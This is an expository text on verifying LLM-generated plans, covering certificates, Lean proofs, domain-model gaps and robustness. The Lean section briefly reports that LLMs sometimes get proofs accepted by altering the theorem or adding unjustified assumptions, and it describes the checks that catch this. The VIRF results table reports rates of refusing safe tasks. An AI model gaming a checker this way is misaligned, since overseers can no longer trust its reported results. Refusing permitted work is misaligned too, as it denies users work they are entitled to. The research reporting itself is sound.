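Planning researchers have also developed "excuses", which *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes as changes to the initial facts or the domain model that would make a task solvable. For the van, one excuse is adding a charger at the clinic. This is useful because someone can then check whether the clinic has one.

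### Unsolvability certificates

A planner that reports "no plan exists" may have a bug. The 2016 planning competition on unsolvable tasks had a rule against false reports: any planner that wrongly called a task unsolvable lost its results for that domain. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, had the planner write a proof that a separate program could check. The proof, called a certificate, describes a set S of states with three properties:

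1. The start state is in S.
2. No goal state is in S.
3. Every possible action in a state in S leads to another state in S, or to the same one.

Every sequence of actions starts in S and never leaves it, so none can reach the goal. The van's five states form such a set. Every unsolvable task has a certificate, because the set of all its reachable states has these three properties.

A certificate can describe the states instead of listing them. If the van had 20 boxes to deliver, it could reach about 3.5 billion states, but one sentence would cover them all: either the van is at the clinic without a charge, or it is at the depot with a charge and box 1 is not at the clinic. Eriksson and colleagues write such descriptions as logical formulas, in forms that let the checker test the three properties efficiently.

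Not every task has such a short certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that, in the worst case, certificate length grows exponentially with the size of the task unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most computer scientists believe they are not. They developed certificates for tasks whose actions take time. Their method first converts the task into another formal language, and they stress that the certificate proves nothing about the original task if that conversion is wrong.

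Eriksson and colleagues tested certificates on 702 unsolvable tasks. With the better of two search methods, the original planner proved 223 of them unsolvable within 30 minutes each. The version that wrote certificates proved 191, and the separate checker confirmed 155 of these within four hours each. The other 36 checks ran out of time or memory without finding a faulty certificate. Checking that no plan exists can therefore take hours, much longer than the seconds usually needed to check a plan.

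*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends the idea to plan cost. It describes certificates showing that no cheaper plan exists, and an existing general-purpose proof checker can test them. If the van's manager asked for a delivery under a certain cost, such a certificate could show that the rules don't allow one.

### LLM-written search programs

An LLM can also write code for a search program instead of writing individual plans. Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two Python functions, one that lists every state reachable by one action and one that tests for the goal. A person reviewed the code and asked for corrections. An ordinary search program then used the two functions without calling the LLM again. If the search runs out of new states without reaching the goal, no plan exists for the problem as the code defines it.

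The search solved 1,361 of 1,362 Game of 24 puzzles and reported that the remaining one had no solution, all in less than seven seconds. It also solved all 502 Blocksworld tasks, after an average of 2.8 exchanges with GPT-4 to get the first function right.

But an empty result is reliable only if the code finds every possible next state and calculates correctly. The sample code in the paper fails on the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8. They have one solution:

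8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24

Python rounds 8/3, so it computes 23.99999999999999 instead of 24. The code accepts only a result of exactly 24, so it would report that no solution exists. This may well be the puzzle that Katz and colleagues counted as unsolvable. There are 1,362 combinations of four numbers from 1 to 13 that can make 24, and the collection has the same number of puzzles, which suggests that all of them have solutions.

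In *Automating Thought of Search* (2026), Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a system that runs unit tests (small automatic tests of the code) and sends the errors back to the LLM. It reached 100% accuracy in every domain they tried. Such tests find many mistakes but can miss one that affects only an unusual case, such as the rounding error above.

### Planning programs with completeness proofs

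Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, used proofs to cover the cases that tests might miss. They had GPT-5.6-Sol write one program for each domain, intended to solve every task in it. In the Spanner domain, for example, a man walks a one-way path to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once. The program has him pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

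The LLM writes the program in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Ordinary software converts the PDDL rules into Lean, so the LLM has no part in that translation. The LLM then has to prove a theorem about its program, `solve`:

For every start state s and goal g that meet the stated constraints, solve(s, g) is executable from s and reaches g.

Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof. LLMs sometimes get a proof accepted by changing the theorem or adding an unjustified assumption. Stein and colleagues therefore check that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. They also reject code that changes how Lean reads later lines, and recheck the finished file from scratch.

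Stein and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol a strategy from earlier work for each of the 13 domains. The LLM wrote a program for each domain, and every program solved its six test tasks. It then proved 12 of the programs complete, including those for Blocksworld, Logistics and Spanner. Seven proofs succeeded when the LLM wrote them as a whole, and the other five when it wrote them one lemma at a time. Each domain took between 9 and 54 minutes. The Transport program solved every easy and medium competition task the researchers tried, but the LLM couldn't prove that it always would.

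The user has to supply the constraints, such as requiring at least as many spanners as nuts. For the van, one constraint would be that the clinic has a charger. A program that has been proved correct always returns a valid plan for a task that meets the constraints. If the charger is missing, the theorem doesn't apply, and the program's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. The user should also confirm that real tasks meet the constraints. If the constraints contradict each other, the theorem is true but useless because no task can meet them, like the LLM's proof about a natural number x with 3ˣ = 5.

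### What to do with an empty result

All of these proofs are about the domain model. The certificate for the van is correct if the rules list no charger at the clinic, but the van could still get home if there were an ordinary wall socket behind the building. It therefore makes sense to find out what the rules allow before asking whether they match the world:

1. Report "no plan found", not "impossible". Keep plans that the checker couldn't read or decide separate from plans that it rejected.
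2. Run a complete planner or solver on the same domain model. If it finds a plan, check that plan in the usual way. If the plan passes, the LLM had missed a valid plan.
3. If the planner runs out of time, try a longer limit, a different planner or a better LLM. If none of them finds a plan or proves that there isn't one, tell the user that the question is still open.
4. If the planner reports that no plan exists, ask it for a certificate and run a separate checker on it. When the planner can't write certificates, agreement from a second, independently written planner is weaker evidence but still worth having.
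5. Use an unsatisfiable core or an excuse to find the rules responsible, and ask someone who knows the clinic whether they are true. Show this person the rejected plans as well, since one of them might work.
6. If a rule is wrong, such as a precondition that demands the abolished permit, correct it, test the rules again and restart the loop. If the rules are right, tell the manager which requirements conflict. The LLM can suggest which one to relax, but the manager should decide.

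## How gaps in the domain model lead to wrong verdicts

Faults in the written rules can make a verifier reject plans that would work, as the abolished parking permit did, or accept plans that would fail. No domain model matches the world in every detail, so it helps to know how much must match to guarantee that an accepted plan will succeed.

### When an accepted plan must work

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) treats the action rules in a domain model as a set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. If every transition in the written model is also a transition in the world, every plan that is valid in the model works in the world, given the same start state and goal. If instead the written model contains every real transition, the checker never rejects a plan that would work. A model whose actions all have impossible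 preconditions trivially meets the first condition because it has no transitions, but it is useless because the checker then rejects every plan that contains an action.

In practice the start state and the goal can be wrong too. Say that a written state matches the real situation if the two agree on every fact that the domain model mentions. An accepted plan is certain to succeed if four premises are true:

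1. The written start state matches the real one.
2. Whenever an action's written precondition is true, its real precondition is true as well.
3. If the written state matches the real one before a possible action, the two still match afterwards.
4. Whenever the written goal is true, the real goal is true as well.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. Let sᵢ be the written state after i actions and wᵢ the real situation at that point. The claim is that the first i actions are possible in the world and that sᵢ matches wᵢ. For i = 0, this is premise 1. Suppose the claim is true for some i. The checker accepted the plan, so the next action's written precondition is true in sᵢ, and therefore also in wᵢ. By premise 2, the action is possible in the world, and by premise 3, sᵢ₊₁ matches wᵢ₊₁. The claim is therefore true after the last action. The written goal is true in the final written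 state, so it is true in the final real situation, and by premise 4 the real goal is true.

A bad plan can pass the check if any one of the four premises is false, even if the other three are true and the checker has no bugs.

| Premise dropped | What is wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. start state | the file lists the van as charged, but nobody plugged it in overnight | Plan B passes, and the van never leaves the depot |
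| 2. preconditions | `unload` really requires someone to open the clinic's loading bay | Plan B passes, and the box stays in the van |
| 3. effects | the rules omit that `drive` uses up the charge | Plan A passes, and the van is stranded |
| 4. goal | the written goal asks only for the box to be at the clinic | load, drive, unload passes, and the van stays at the clinic |

If the premises hold, the plan works, but a plan can also work when a premise is false. Plan B recharges the van, so it works even if the rules omit the loss of charge.

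*UniDomain* (2025) gives a rough idea of which premises fail in practice. It describes a robot system that learns PDDL rules from demonstrations and plans with them. Of its planning failures, 53.4% came from vision errors that produced a wrong start state, 33.3% from missing actions or facts, and 13.3% from misread goals. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 15 failures, so the exact proportions are unreliable, but they suggest that correct action rules are not enough to prevent planning failures.

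### Which mistakes cause which wrong verdict

The van's preconditions and goals are all positive, meaning that they require facts to be true, never false. For such rules, the written state doesn't have to match the world exactly. To rule out false acceptances, it is enough that every fact in the written state is true in the world, or sᵢ ⊆ wᵢ. Using M for the written rules and W for the real ones, this relation survives an action if

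Add_M ⊆ Add_W and Del_M ⊇ Del_W

because then

(sᵢ \ Del_M) ∪ Add_M ⊆ (wᵢ \ Del_W) ∪ Add_W

In words, the written rules may omit facts that an action makes true or list extra facts as made false, but they may not list extra facts as made true or omit facts that the action makes false. Reversing every inclusion gives the conditions that rule out false rejections. The table follows from these two arguments.

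| Mistake in the written rules | Wrong verdict it can cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| missing precondition | false acceptance | `drive` doesn't require a charge, so Plan A passes |
| missing delete effect | false acceptance | `drive` doesn't use up the charge, so Plan A passes |
| superfluous add effect | false acceptance | `drive` leaves the van charged, because the author assumed that staff plug it in on arrival, so Plan A passes |
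| superfluous precondition | false rejection | `charge` requires the van to be at the depot, so Plan B fails |
| missing add effect | false rejection | `charge` doesn't make the van charged, so Plan B fails |
| superfluous delete effect | false rejection | `load` uses up the charge, so Plan B fails |

Mistakes in the start state and the goal follow the same pattern. The verifier can wrongly accept a plan if the start state includes a false fact or the goal is missing a condition. It can wrongly reject a plan if the start state is missing a fact or the goal includes an unnecessary condition.

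Whether a mistake in the domain model does any harm depends on the plan. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) gives an example with two actions, a₁ followed by a₂. It is uncertain whether a₁ requires a fact p₁ that is false at the start, whether a₂ achieves the goal, and whether a₂ makes p₁ false, so there are eight possible versions of the model. If one impossible action ruins the whole plan, the plan fails in the four versions where a₁ requires p₁. The other two uncertainties make no difference, because a₁ achieves the goal by itself and nothing later needs p₁. Nguyen and colleagues instead treat an impossible action as having no effect, so the plan fails only in the two versions where a₁ requires p₁ and a₂ does not achieve the goal.

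According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), most planning methods for uncertain rules start with the most optimistic reading. They ignore possible preconditions and possible delete effects, and assume that every possible add effect occurs. These assumptions combine all three causes of false acceptance in the table. They are reasonable for finding candidate plans, but a checker that made them would accept any plan with some chance of success.

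The two-way test for comparing drafts can show whether a draft is too general or too restrictive when one of the domain models is known to be correct. Oswald and colleagues treat a draft as too general if plans from the reference model pass in the draft but many of the draft's own plans fail in the reference model, and as too restrictive if the reverse happens. *SPAR* (2025) uses the same two tests on LLM-written rules for drones.

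### When the directions reverse

When a precondition is negative, meaning that it requires a fact to be false, mistakes in the effects on that fact have the opposite result. Suppose the van must not drive while its charging cable is attached, and that `charge` attaches the cable and a new action, `unplug`, detaches it. If the rules omit that `charge` attaches the cable, the missing add effect causes a false acceptance, because Plan B passes without an `unplug` step and the van drives away with the cable attached. If the rules omit that `unplug` detaches the cable, the missing delete effect causes false rejections, because the checker rejects every plan in which the van drives after charging.

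Errors from missing preconditions still go in one direction, because dropping a requirement always loosens the rules. A modeler can also restore the original pattern by replacing "cable attached" with its opposite, "cable free", and making `drive` require it. If some actions require a fact to be true and others require it to be false, one wrong effect can make the verifier accept some invalid plans and reject some valid ones.

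Conditional effects, which happen only in some circumstances, can reverse the directions even when every precondition is positive. Suppose driving drains the battery only when the van's refrigerator is on, and `load` switches the refrigerator on. If the rules omit this effect of `load`, the checker calculates that the van still has a charge at the clinic and accepts Plan A. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) therefore requires that every plan made with the rules its method learns be possible in the world and lead to the same states there.

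### Two faults in the van's rules

An earlier section showed step by step that Plan A passes if the rules omit the loss of charge. Now suppose the author also wrongly believes that the van can charge only at the depot. The checker accepts Plan B's load, drive and unload steps but rejects the plan at the charging step because the van is at the clinic. The table shows the verdicts with each fault alone and with both together. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

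| Written rules | Plan A (strands the van) | Plan B (works) |
|---|---|---|
| correct | rejected | accepted |
| loss of charge omitted | **accepted** | accepted |
| charging only at the depot | rejected | **rejected** |
| both faults | **accepted** | **rejected** |

The two faults are especially harmful together in a generate-and-test loop. If the LLM starts with Plan B, which works, the checker reports that `charge` is impossible at the clinic. The simplest repair is to delete that step, which gives Plan A. Plan A passes the check but strands the van.

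If the domain model's only fault is the restriction on charging, no plan passes, and a complete planner would correctly prove from the wrong rules that no valid plan exists. The clinic doesn't get its box, which may be serious, but the manager at least knows that something needs attention. With a false acceptance, the manager doesn't find out until the van fails to come back.

### Gaps that no single rule repairs

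Each of the van's faults can be fixed by correcting one line, but other gaps would require an endless number of added lines. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). A rowboat can be used to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and compatible with each other. An author can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

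In the section *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy illustrates the problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. Once the puzzle excludes bridges, the person proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

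A domain model may lack an action that is possible in reality. If an electric van could charge from a wall socket through an extension lead, but the rules contain no such action, the checker would reject any plan that used it. A missing action doesn't cause false acceptances, because it only removes real transitions from the domain model. But an LLM may well propose useful actions that the domain model's author never thought of, and the checker would reject them with the same message, "no such action", that it gives for impossible ones.

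Missing facts have the opposite effect. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot that takes parts from a 3D printer to a worker and has to cool the hot ones first. If the rules have no fact for temperature, `deliver` doesn't require the part to be cool, and `apply_coolant` only makes it wet. A plan that delivers a hot part without cooling it is then valid. In another example, the rules for packing boxes don't record which items are fragile, so a valid plan may stack things on top of fragile items.

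When a domain model omits a fact entirely, the fact is missing from both preconditions and effects, so the rules can only become looser. To fix this, the modeler has to add the fact to every action that depends on it or changes it, and someone has to supply its value in every start state, perhaps with a new sensor. Sharma and colleagues call such gaps unknown unknowns, in contrast to known unknowns, which are facts that the robot's rules include but the robot can't see.

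The sea monster is an event that the planner doesn't cause. In the van example, such an event might be someone parking in front of the charger or carrying the box to another room. The basic PDDL update leaves every fact unchanged unless the current action changes it, so an outside event breaks premise 3 even if every action rule is correct. The event can make an approved plan fail, or it can make a rejected plan succeed, as when a porter loads the box. An author can write the expected events in PDDL+, but that list has no natural end either.

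Goals also omit what people take for granted. A manager who asks for the box to be at the clinic doesn't add that its contents should be intact, or that the van shouldn't block the ambulance entrance. Some of these expectations are about what happens while the plan is carried out, so even a complete description of the final state wouldn't include them.

### McCarthy's remedy

McCarthy's solution is to write one general condition in place of the endless list. For the van, it would be

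if no z prevents `drive` in state s, then `drive` succeeds in s

where z can be anything at all: a flat battery, a fallen tree or a sea monster. A method called circumscription then adds the assumption that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. In logical terms, it considers only the interpretations of the facts in which as few things as possible count as obstacles. If nothing in the facts implies an obstacle, the van can drive.

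In ordinary logic, adding a fact never overturns a conclusion, but under circumscription it can. McCarthy's example is the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak," which undermines the standard solution without contradicting anything in the puzzle. He concludes that circumscription works as a rule of inference in puzzles, while "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

PDDL preconditions involve a similar assumption, that nothing beyond the listed conditions can prevent an action. The checker therefore treats the action as possible once all those conditions are true.

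McCarthy also doubted that probabilities would remove the need for such conjectures. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have listed the unusual possibilities, let alone assigned them probabilities.

### What to do with a fact nobody recorded

Classical PDDL describes states under the closed-world assumption, which treats any unrecorded fact as false. The open-world assumption treats an unrecorded fact as unknown. If the van's file doesn't mention a charger at the clinic, a closed-world checker treats the charger as absent, while an open-world checker treats its presence as unknown.

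*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the closed-world assumption makes PDDL unsuitable for checking robots' plans. In one of its main examples, a robot has no information about whether a stove works. A closed-world checker has to reject a plan to cook on it, while an open-world checker can ask whether it works. In the other, a sensor fails to report that a liquid is flammable, so a closed-world checker treats it as non-flammable, which could be disastrous.

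A missing record causes opposite errors in these examples. The checker rejects a plan if no record says the stove works, but accepts one if no record says the liquid is flammable. The liquid rule could instead require a record that the liquid is safe to heat, and a closed-world checker would then reject the plan if that record were missing. The closed-world assumption is therefore dangerous mainly when a rule treats a missing record as evidence of safety.

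### The kitchen robot's results

Wu and colleagues' system, VIRF, checks plans that an LLM writes for a household robot. It simulates the plan one action at a time and uses a logical reasoner to look for unsafe states, such as a running microwave that contains metal. If the reasoner finds one, VIRF reports the cause to the LLM, which can then revise the plan or give up. In one example, the LLM revises the plan so that the robot moves soup from a metal pot to a glass bowl.

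The main test used 210 tasks in simulated kitchens, with Gemini 2.5 as the LLM. The table compares the full system with the LLM alone and with reduced versions of the system.

| Method | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals met | Safe tasks refused | Unsafe tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% | 32.7% |
| LLM with the safety rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
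| VIRF without explanations | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| VIRF with only the rules from safety documents | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% | 31.9% |
| VIRF with only the hand-written rules | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% | 19.5% |
| Full VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The results are good, but they are little evidence about the open-world assumption because none of the comparisons includes a closed-world checker. Wu and colleagues also corrected the descriptions of the kitchens by hand before the test, which would have left few relevant facts unknown. In a separate test on 30 scenes, their vision system scored only 76.3% at identifying the objects.

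With 92 rules drawn from safety documents, the checker barely improved on the LLM alone. Almost all of the improvement came from a short list of hand-written common-sense rules, which safety documents rarely state because their readers already know them. This is an example of the qualification problem. Wu and colleagues describe the hand-written rules as general, but some of them ban throwing, dropping, breaking or dirtying things, and those four actions account for about 45% of the benchmark's hazards. The score might not be 0% in a kitchen with other hazards. The researchers warn that the system can't protect against risks that its rules don't cover.

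### Accept, reject or ask

An open-world checker can treat a fact as unknown, but the plan must still be either carried out or not. When a plan depends on an unknown fact, the checker can accept the plan and risk a false acceptance, reject it and risk a false rejection, or ask someone about the fact.

VIRF's detailed checking procedure returns "safe" if the reasoner reaches the end of the plan without deriving a hazard. Suppose a bowl is in a running microwave and nothing indicates what it is made of. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner can't conclude that the bowl is metal, so the rule against metal in a running microwave doesn't apply, and without another rule the plan would pass. Wu and colleagues therefore add a rule that a running microwave is unsafe if it contains an object labelled as having an unknown material.

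They also acknowledge that without a suitable rule, the system wouldn't know that putting a cat in a microwave is unsafe. They address this by writing broad rules, such as one about any living thing in a microwave. A broad rule covers many cases, but someone still has to think of each category.

Wu and colleagues also tested three scenes with deliberate errors: a plate described as both plastic and metallic, a cleaning spray of unknown composition, and a tomato-slicing task with no knife. The system never went ahead with a hazardous plan. But the checker could detect these errors because the contradiction and the unknown composition were in the description, and the plan needed the missing knife. A dangerous object that the vision system overlooks, such as a bottle of bleach, is harder to catch because nothing in the description would prompt a question about it. Wu and colleagues note that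 the checker could not detect a hazard omitted in this way, but none of the three scenes included one.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* handles unknown facts more cautiously, by keeping observed facts separate from an LLM's guesses. The system can use a guess to discard a candidate plan, but it accepts a plan only if observed facts support every precondition. In the van example, it would not approve Plan B based on an LLM's guess that the clinic has a charger. Someone would have to phone the clinic to check, or the system would reject the plan. A wrong guess can therefore lead the system to discard a good plan but not to approve a bad one.

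Asking isn't perfect either, because the answer may be wrong. If Q is the set of facts that the system has looked up and ε(p) is the largest possible chance of error for fact p, the paper proves that

Pr(the accepted plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p), summed over p in Q

If three look-ups are each wrong at most 2% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 94%. The bound adds the three error probabilities, so it holds even if the errors aren't independent.

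However, the proof assumes that the initial observations are correct and that any plan the checker accepts is feasible when all its facts are correct. The second assumption presumes that the action rules and the goal are correct, so the 94% covers only mistakes in the facts that the system looked up. According to the paper, the system can patch its checker when an observation contradicts a fact inferred from the rules, which suggests that the rules are sometimes wrong.

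Asking questions helps when the rules include a fact whose value is unknown, such as whether the clinic's charger is working. But if the rules contain no fact about temperature, nothing prompts either system to ask whether the box has to stay cold.

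## Guarantees when the domain model is known to be incomplete

An author who can't complete a domain model can still limit the damage from its gaps. The author can mark the doubtful rules and calculate how likely a plan is to succeed despite them, or learn cautious rules from records of past deliveries. The author can also have someone look up the doubtful facts before the van leaves. Each method gives a different guarantee and has different drawbacks.

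### Marking the doubtful rules

Nguyen and colleagues let the author list possible preconditions and effects of an action next to the certain ones. Each mark has a weight, which is the author's estimate of the probability that the precondition or effect is real. If the author gives no estimate, the weight is ½. A completion is a version of the domain model that settles every mark one way or the other, so K marks give 2ᴷ completions, and exactly one of them is assumed to describe the world. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it works:

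R(π) = Σ Pr(D), summed over the completions D in which π reaches the goal

If the marks are independent, Pr(D) is a product with one factor per mark. The factor is the mark's weight if the mark is real in D, and one minus that weight if it isn't.

Suppose the van's manager has three doubts:

- Driving uses up the charge (probability 0.9).
- Charging works only at the depot (0.2).
- Unloading needs a signature that neither Plan A nor Plan B obtains (0.1).

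The table lists all eight completions, on the assumption that an impossible action ends the plan.

| Driving uses the charge | Charging only at the depot | Signature needed | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.018 | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | no | 0.162 | fails | fails |
| yes | no | yes | 0.072 | fails | fails |
| yes | no | no | 0.648 | fails | works |
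| no | yes | yes | 0.002 | fails | fails |
| no | yes | no | 0.018 | works | fails |
| no | no | yes | 0.008 | fails | fails |
| no | no | no | 0.072 | works | works |

Each plan works in two of the eight completions, so counting completions doesn't show which plan is more likely to work. Plan A works if driving leaves the charge intact and unloading requires no signature, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Plan B works if the clinic's charger works and unloading requires no signature, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

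The manager's weights are guesses, but the ranking of the plans is more reliable than the numbers. Plan A would come out ahead only if charging were more likely to be restricted to the depot than driving was to use up the charge. Plan B's robustness of 0.72 would fall to 0.54 if the probability of the charging restriction were 0.4 instead of 0.2. The 0.72 figure also assumes that the two doubts are independent, but a clinic with strict rules might both ban outside vans from its charger and demand signatures. Depending on how much the doubts overlap, Plan B's robustness could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80.

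Robustness concerns rules that are fixed but unknown, not random failures. If a charger works nine times in ten, a second attempt may succeed, but if it is incompatible with the van, every attempt will fail, and a plan with five `charge` steps is no more robust than a plan with one.

### When an action turns out to be impossible

*Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (Nguyen, 2014) compares the two rules for impossible actions mentioned in the previous section. Under "STRIPS execution", named after an early planning system, an impossible action makes the whole plan fail, while under "generous execution" the plan continues. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, 2017) is a journal article on the same subject.

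Under the generous rule, Plan B also works in the completion where charging works only at the depot but driving doesn't use up the charge. The driver plugs in, nothing happens, and the van gets home anyway. This raises Plan B's robustness to 0.738, while Plan A's stays at 0.09. The difference between the two rules can be much larger. In Nguyen and colleagues' two-action example from the previous section, if the first action's doubtful precondition has a weight of 0.9, the plan's robustness is 0.55 under the generous rule but only 0.10 under the strict one.

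The choice should depend on who or what carries out the plan. A driver who finds a dead charger can continue with the rest of the plan, but a script that stops at the first error can't. The generous rule also assumes that a failed attempt is harmless, which isn't true if plugging in the wrong van blows a fuse.

An extra step can make a plan more robust. Suppose the manager adds a `sign` action that is certain to obtain the signature. With this step, Plan B has a robustness of 0.80 under the strict rule and 0.82 under the generous one. No plan can do better than 0.82, because with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, driving uses up the charge and the clinic can't replace it, and then no sequence of actions brings the van home.

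### What it costs to calculate robustness

With three marks, an ordinary checker can test the plan in all eight completions. With 20 marks there are about a million completions, which a fast checker can still test if the plan is short, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. Only marks on actions in the plan matter, so there are often fewer completions to test than the total number of marks suggests.

No known method avoids this growth in every case. Nguyen proved that calculating robustness is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This is true under both execution rules, even if every weight is ½. The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, counting the ways to satisfy a list of conditions of the form "x or y". Each variable becomes an action with one possible effect. For each condition, the plan includes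 the actions for x and y, followed by an action that needs the effect of at least one of them and then uses it up. The plan works in exactly the completions that satisfy every condition, so a fast way to calculate robustness would also be a fast way to count them.

A program can write down the logical conditions under which the plan works and pass them to a weighted model counter, a tool that adds up the probabilities of all the ways to satisfy a formula. For Plan B, the formula requires only that charging isn't restricted to the depot and that unloading needs no signature. Nguyen also derives quick-to-compute lower and upper bounds for the strict rule. Suppose a plan needs "x or y" and "x or z", where each letter stands for a possible effect with probability ½. Each condition is true with probability 0.75. Their product, 0.5625, is a lower bound because x being true satisfies both conditions.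 The smaller of the two probabilities, 0.75, is an upper bound. The exact probability that both conditions hold is 0.625.

A checker can estimate a plan's robustness by drawing completions at random and testing the plan in each. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true value, however many marks there are.

### Finding robust plans

Finding a robust plan is harder than scoring one. Nguyen and colleagues translated the problem into a form that an existing planner, Probabilistic-FF, could handle, and tested it on a delivery task with six heavy containers in two cities. Robots had to load the containers onto trucks, but each make of robot had a 70% chance of being unable to lift them. All robots of one make shared the same fault, so only adding another make could raise a plan's chance of success. With k makes, that chance is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The researchers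 set the minimum robustness at values from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1.

| Makes of robot available | Best possible robustness | Highest target met | Steps in that plan | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 32 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 42 | 42 seconds |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 50 | 108 seconds |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 58 | 253 seconds |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 66 | 551 seconds |

The planner met every achievable target, but robustness made the plans longer, some more than necessary. With five makes available and a target of 0.4, the planner used all five. Nguyen and colleagues say three would have been enough, but by their own formula, two would have been enough.

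The planner did less well in other tests. In a satellite domain where the instruments' lenses came in five materials, each of which might be faulty, it found no plan for a target of 0.7 within 15 minutes, although one with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. When the researchers scattered marks at random over four standard domains, the planner often had few opportunities to improve a plan and had difficulty reaching its target in time. Nguyen's later planner, PISA, uses the quick bounds to search under the strict rule. In most of the domains tested, it was faster and found more robust plans than an earlier planner for incomplete models.

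In a generate-and-test loop, the LLM can propose plans as usual, without a planner of this kind, and the checker can accept the first plan whose robustness reaches a threshold. A plan's robustness is its real chance of success only if the world is one of the completions and the weights are right. A threshold of 1 removes the dependence on the weights because the plan then has to work in every completion, but no plan for the van can meet that threshold.

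### Learning cautious rules from past runs

The manager may not know which rules are doubtful but may have a log of successful deliveries. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to turn such a log into a safe action model, meaning that every plan valid in the model also works in the world. The method is meant for settings where a failure is expensive or the system can't replan, as with tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body.

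The log has to contain the complete state before and after every action. A state here lists each fact as true or false, so "the box is not in the van" is also an entry. For each action a, the program looks at every record ⟨s, a, s′⟩, where s is the state before and s′ the state after, and sets

preconditions of a = everything that appears in every s

effects of a = everything that appears in some s′ but not in the corresponding s

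The learned rules allow an action only when every condition that held each time it was recorded holds again, and they predict only recorded changes. The planner can't use actions missing from the log.

Suppose the log has four facts about each drive, including whether the weather is dry. It starts with one successful run of Plan B, which included two drives on a dry day.

| Record | State before the drive | Preconditions learned so far |
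|---|---|---|
| to the clinic, dry day | van at starting place, charged, box in van, dry | van at starting place, charged, box in van, dry |
| back to the depot, dry day | van at starting place, charged, box not in van, dry | van at starting place, charged, dry |
| to the clinic, wet day | van at starting place, charged, box in van, not dry | van at starting place, charged |

The return trip shows that the van can drive without the box. Dry weather remains a precondition after both trips, because nothing in the log rules it out. The checker would therefore reject Plan B on a wet day, which is a false rejection. A single successful drive in the rain removes the needless precondition for good. Somebody has to make that drive outside the system, since the learned rules would never allow it. (The program also learns that the van must not already be at its destination, which does no harm.)

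### Why every accepted plan works

Stern and Juba's proof compares the learned rules with the real ones, one action at a time. A real precondition must have been true whenever the action succeeded, so it is in the learned list. The real rules therefore allow any action that the learned rules allow.

Every effect the program has learned is real, because someone recorded it. But an action may have an effect that never showed up as a change. The fact it makes true must then have been true before every recorded use of the action, so it is among the learned preconditions. Whenever the learned rules allow the action, that fact is already true, and the missing effect would change nothing. The learned and real rules therefore give the same next state. Repeating the argument for each step shows that the whole plan works, as in the transfer proof in the previous section.

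This is stronger than fitting the data. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, point out that a domain model with correct effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful run. Such a model would accept Plan A whether or not the van had a charge. Many programs that learn domain models aim only for consistency. Juba and colleagues also proved that the model their method learns allows everything that any safe model consistent with the same log could allow. The log is equally consistent with a van that can't drive in the rain, so the rejection on a wet day isn't a flaw in the method.

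The proof assumes that the log is complete and correct, that an action has the same effects every time, and that preconditions are plain lists of facts. Accepted plans are as safe after one run as after a thousand, but the verifier accepts fewer plans after one run.

### How many runs are enough

More runs reduce false rejections. Stern and Juba's original method learned separate rules for each combination of objects, so a drive to the clinic taught it nothing about a drive to the depot. Juba and colleagues pool all uses of an action, as the table of drives does. Let N be the number of ways to attach a fact to an action. They proved that

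m ≥ (1/ε) (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

runs are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learned rules are too strict to solve at most a fraction ε of solvable tasks.

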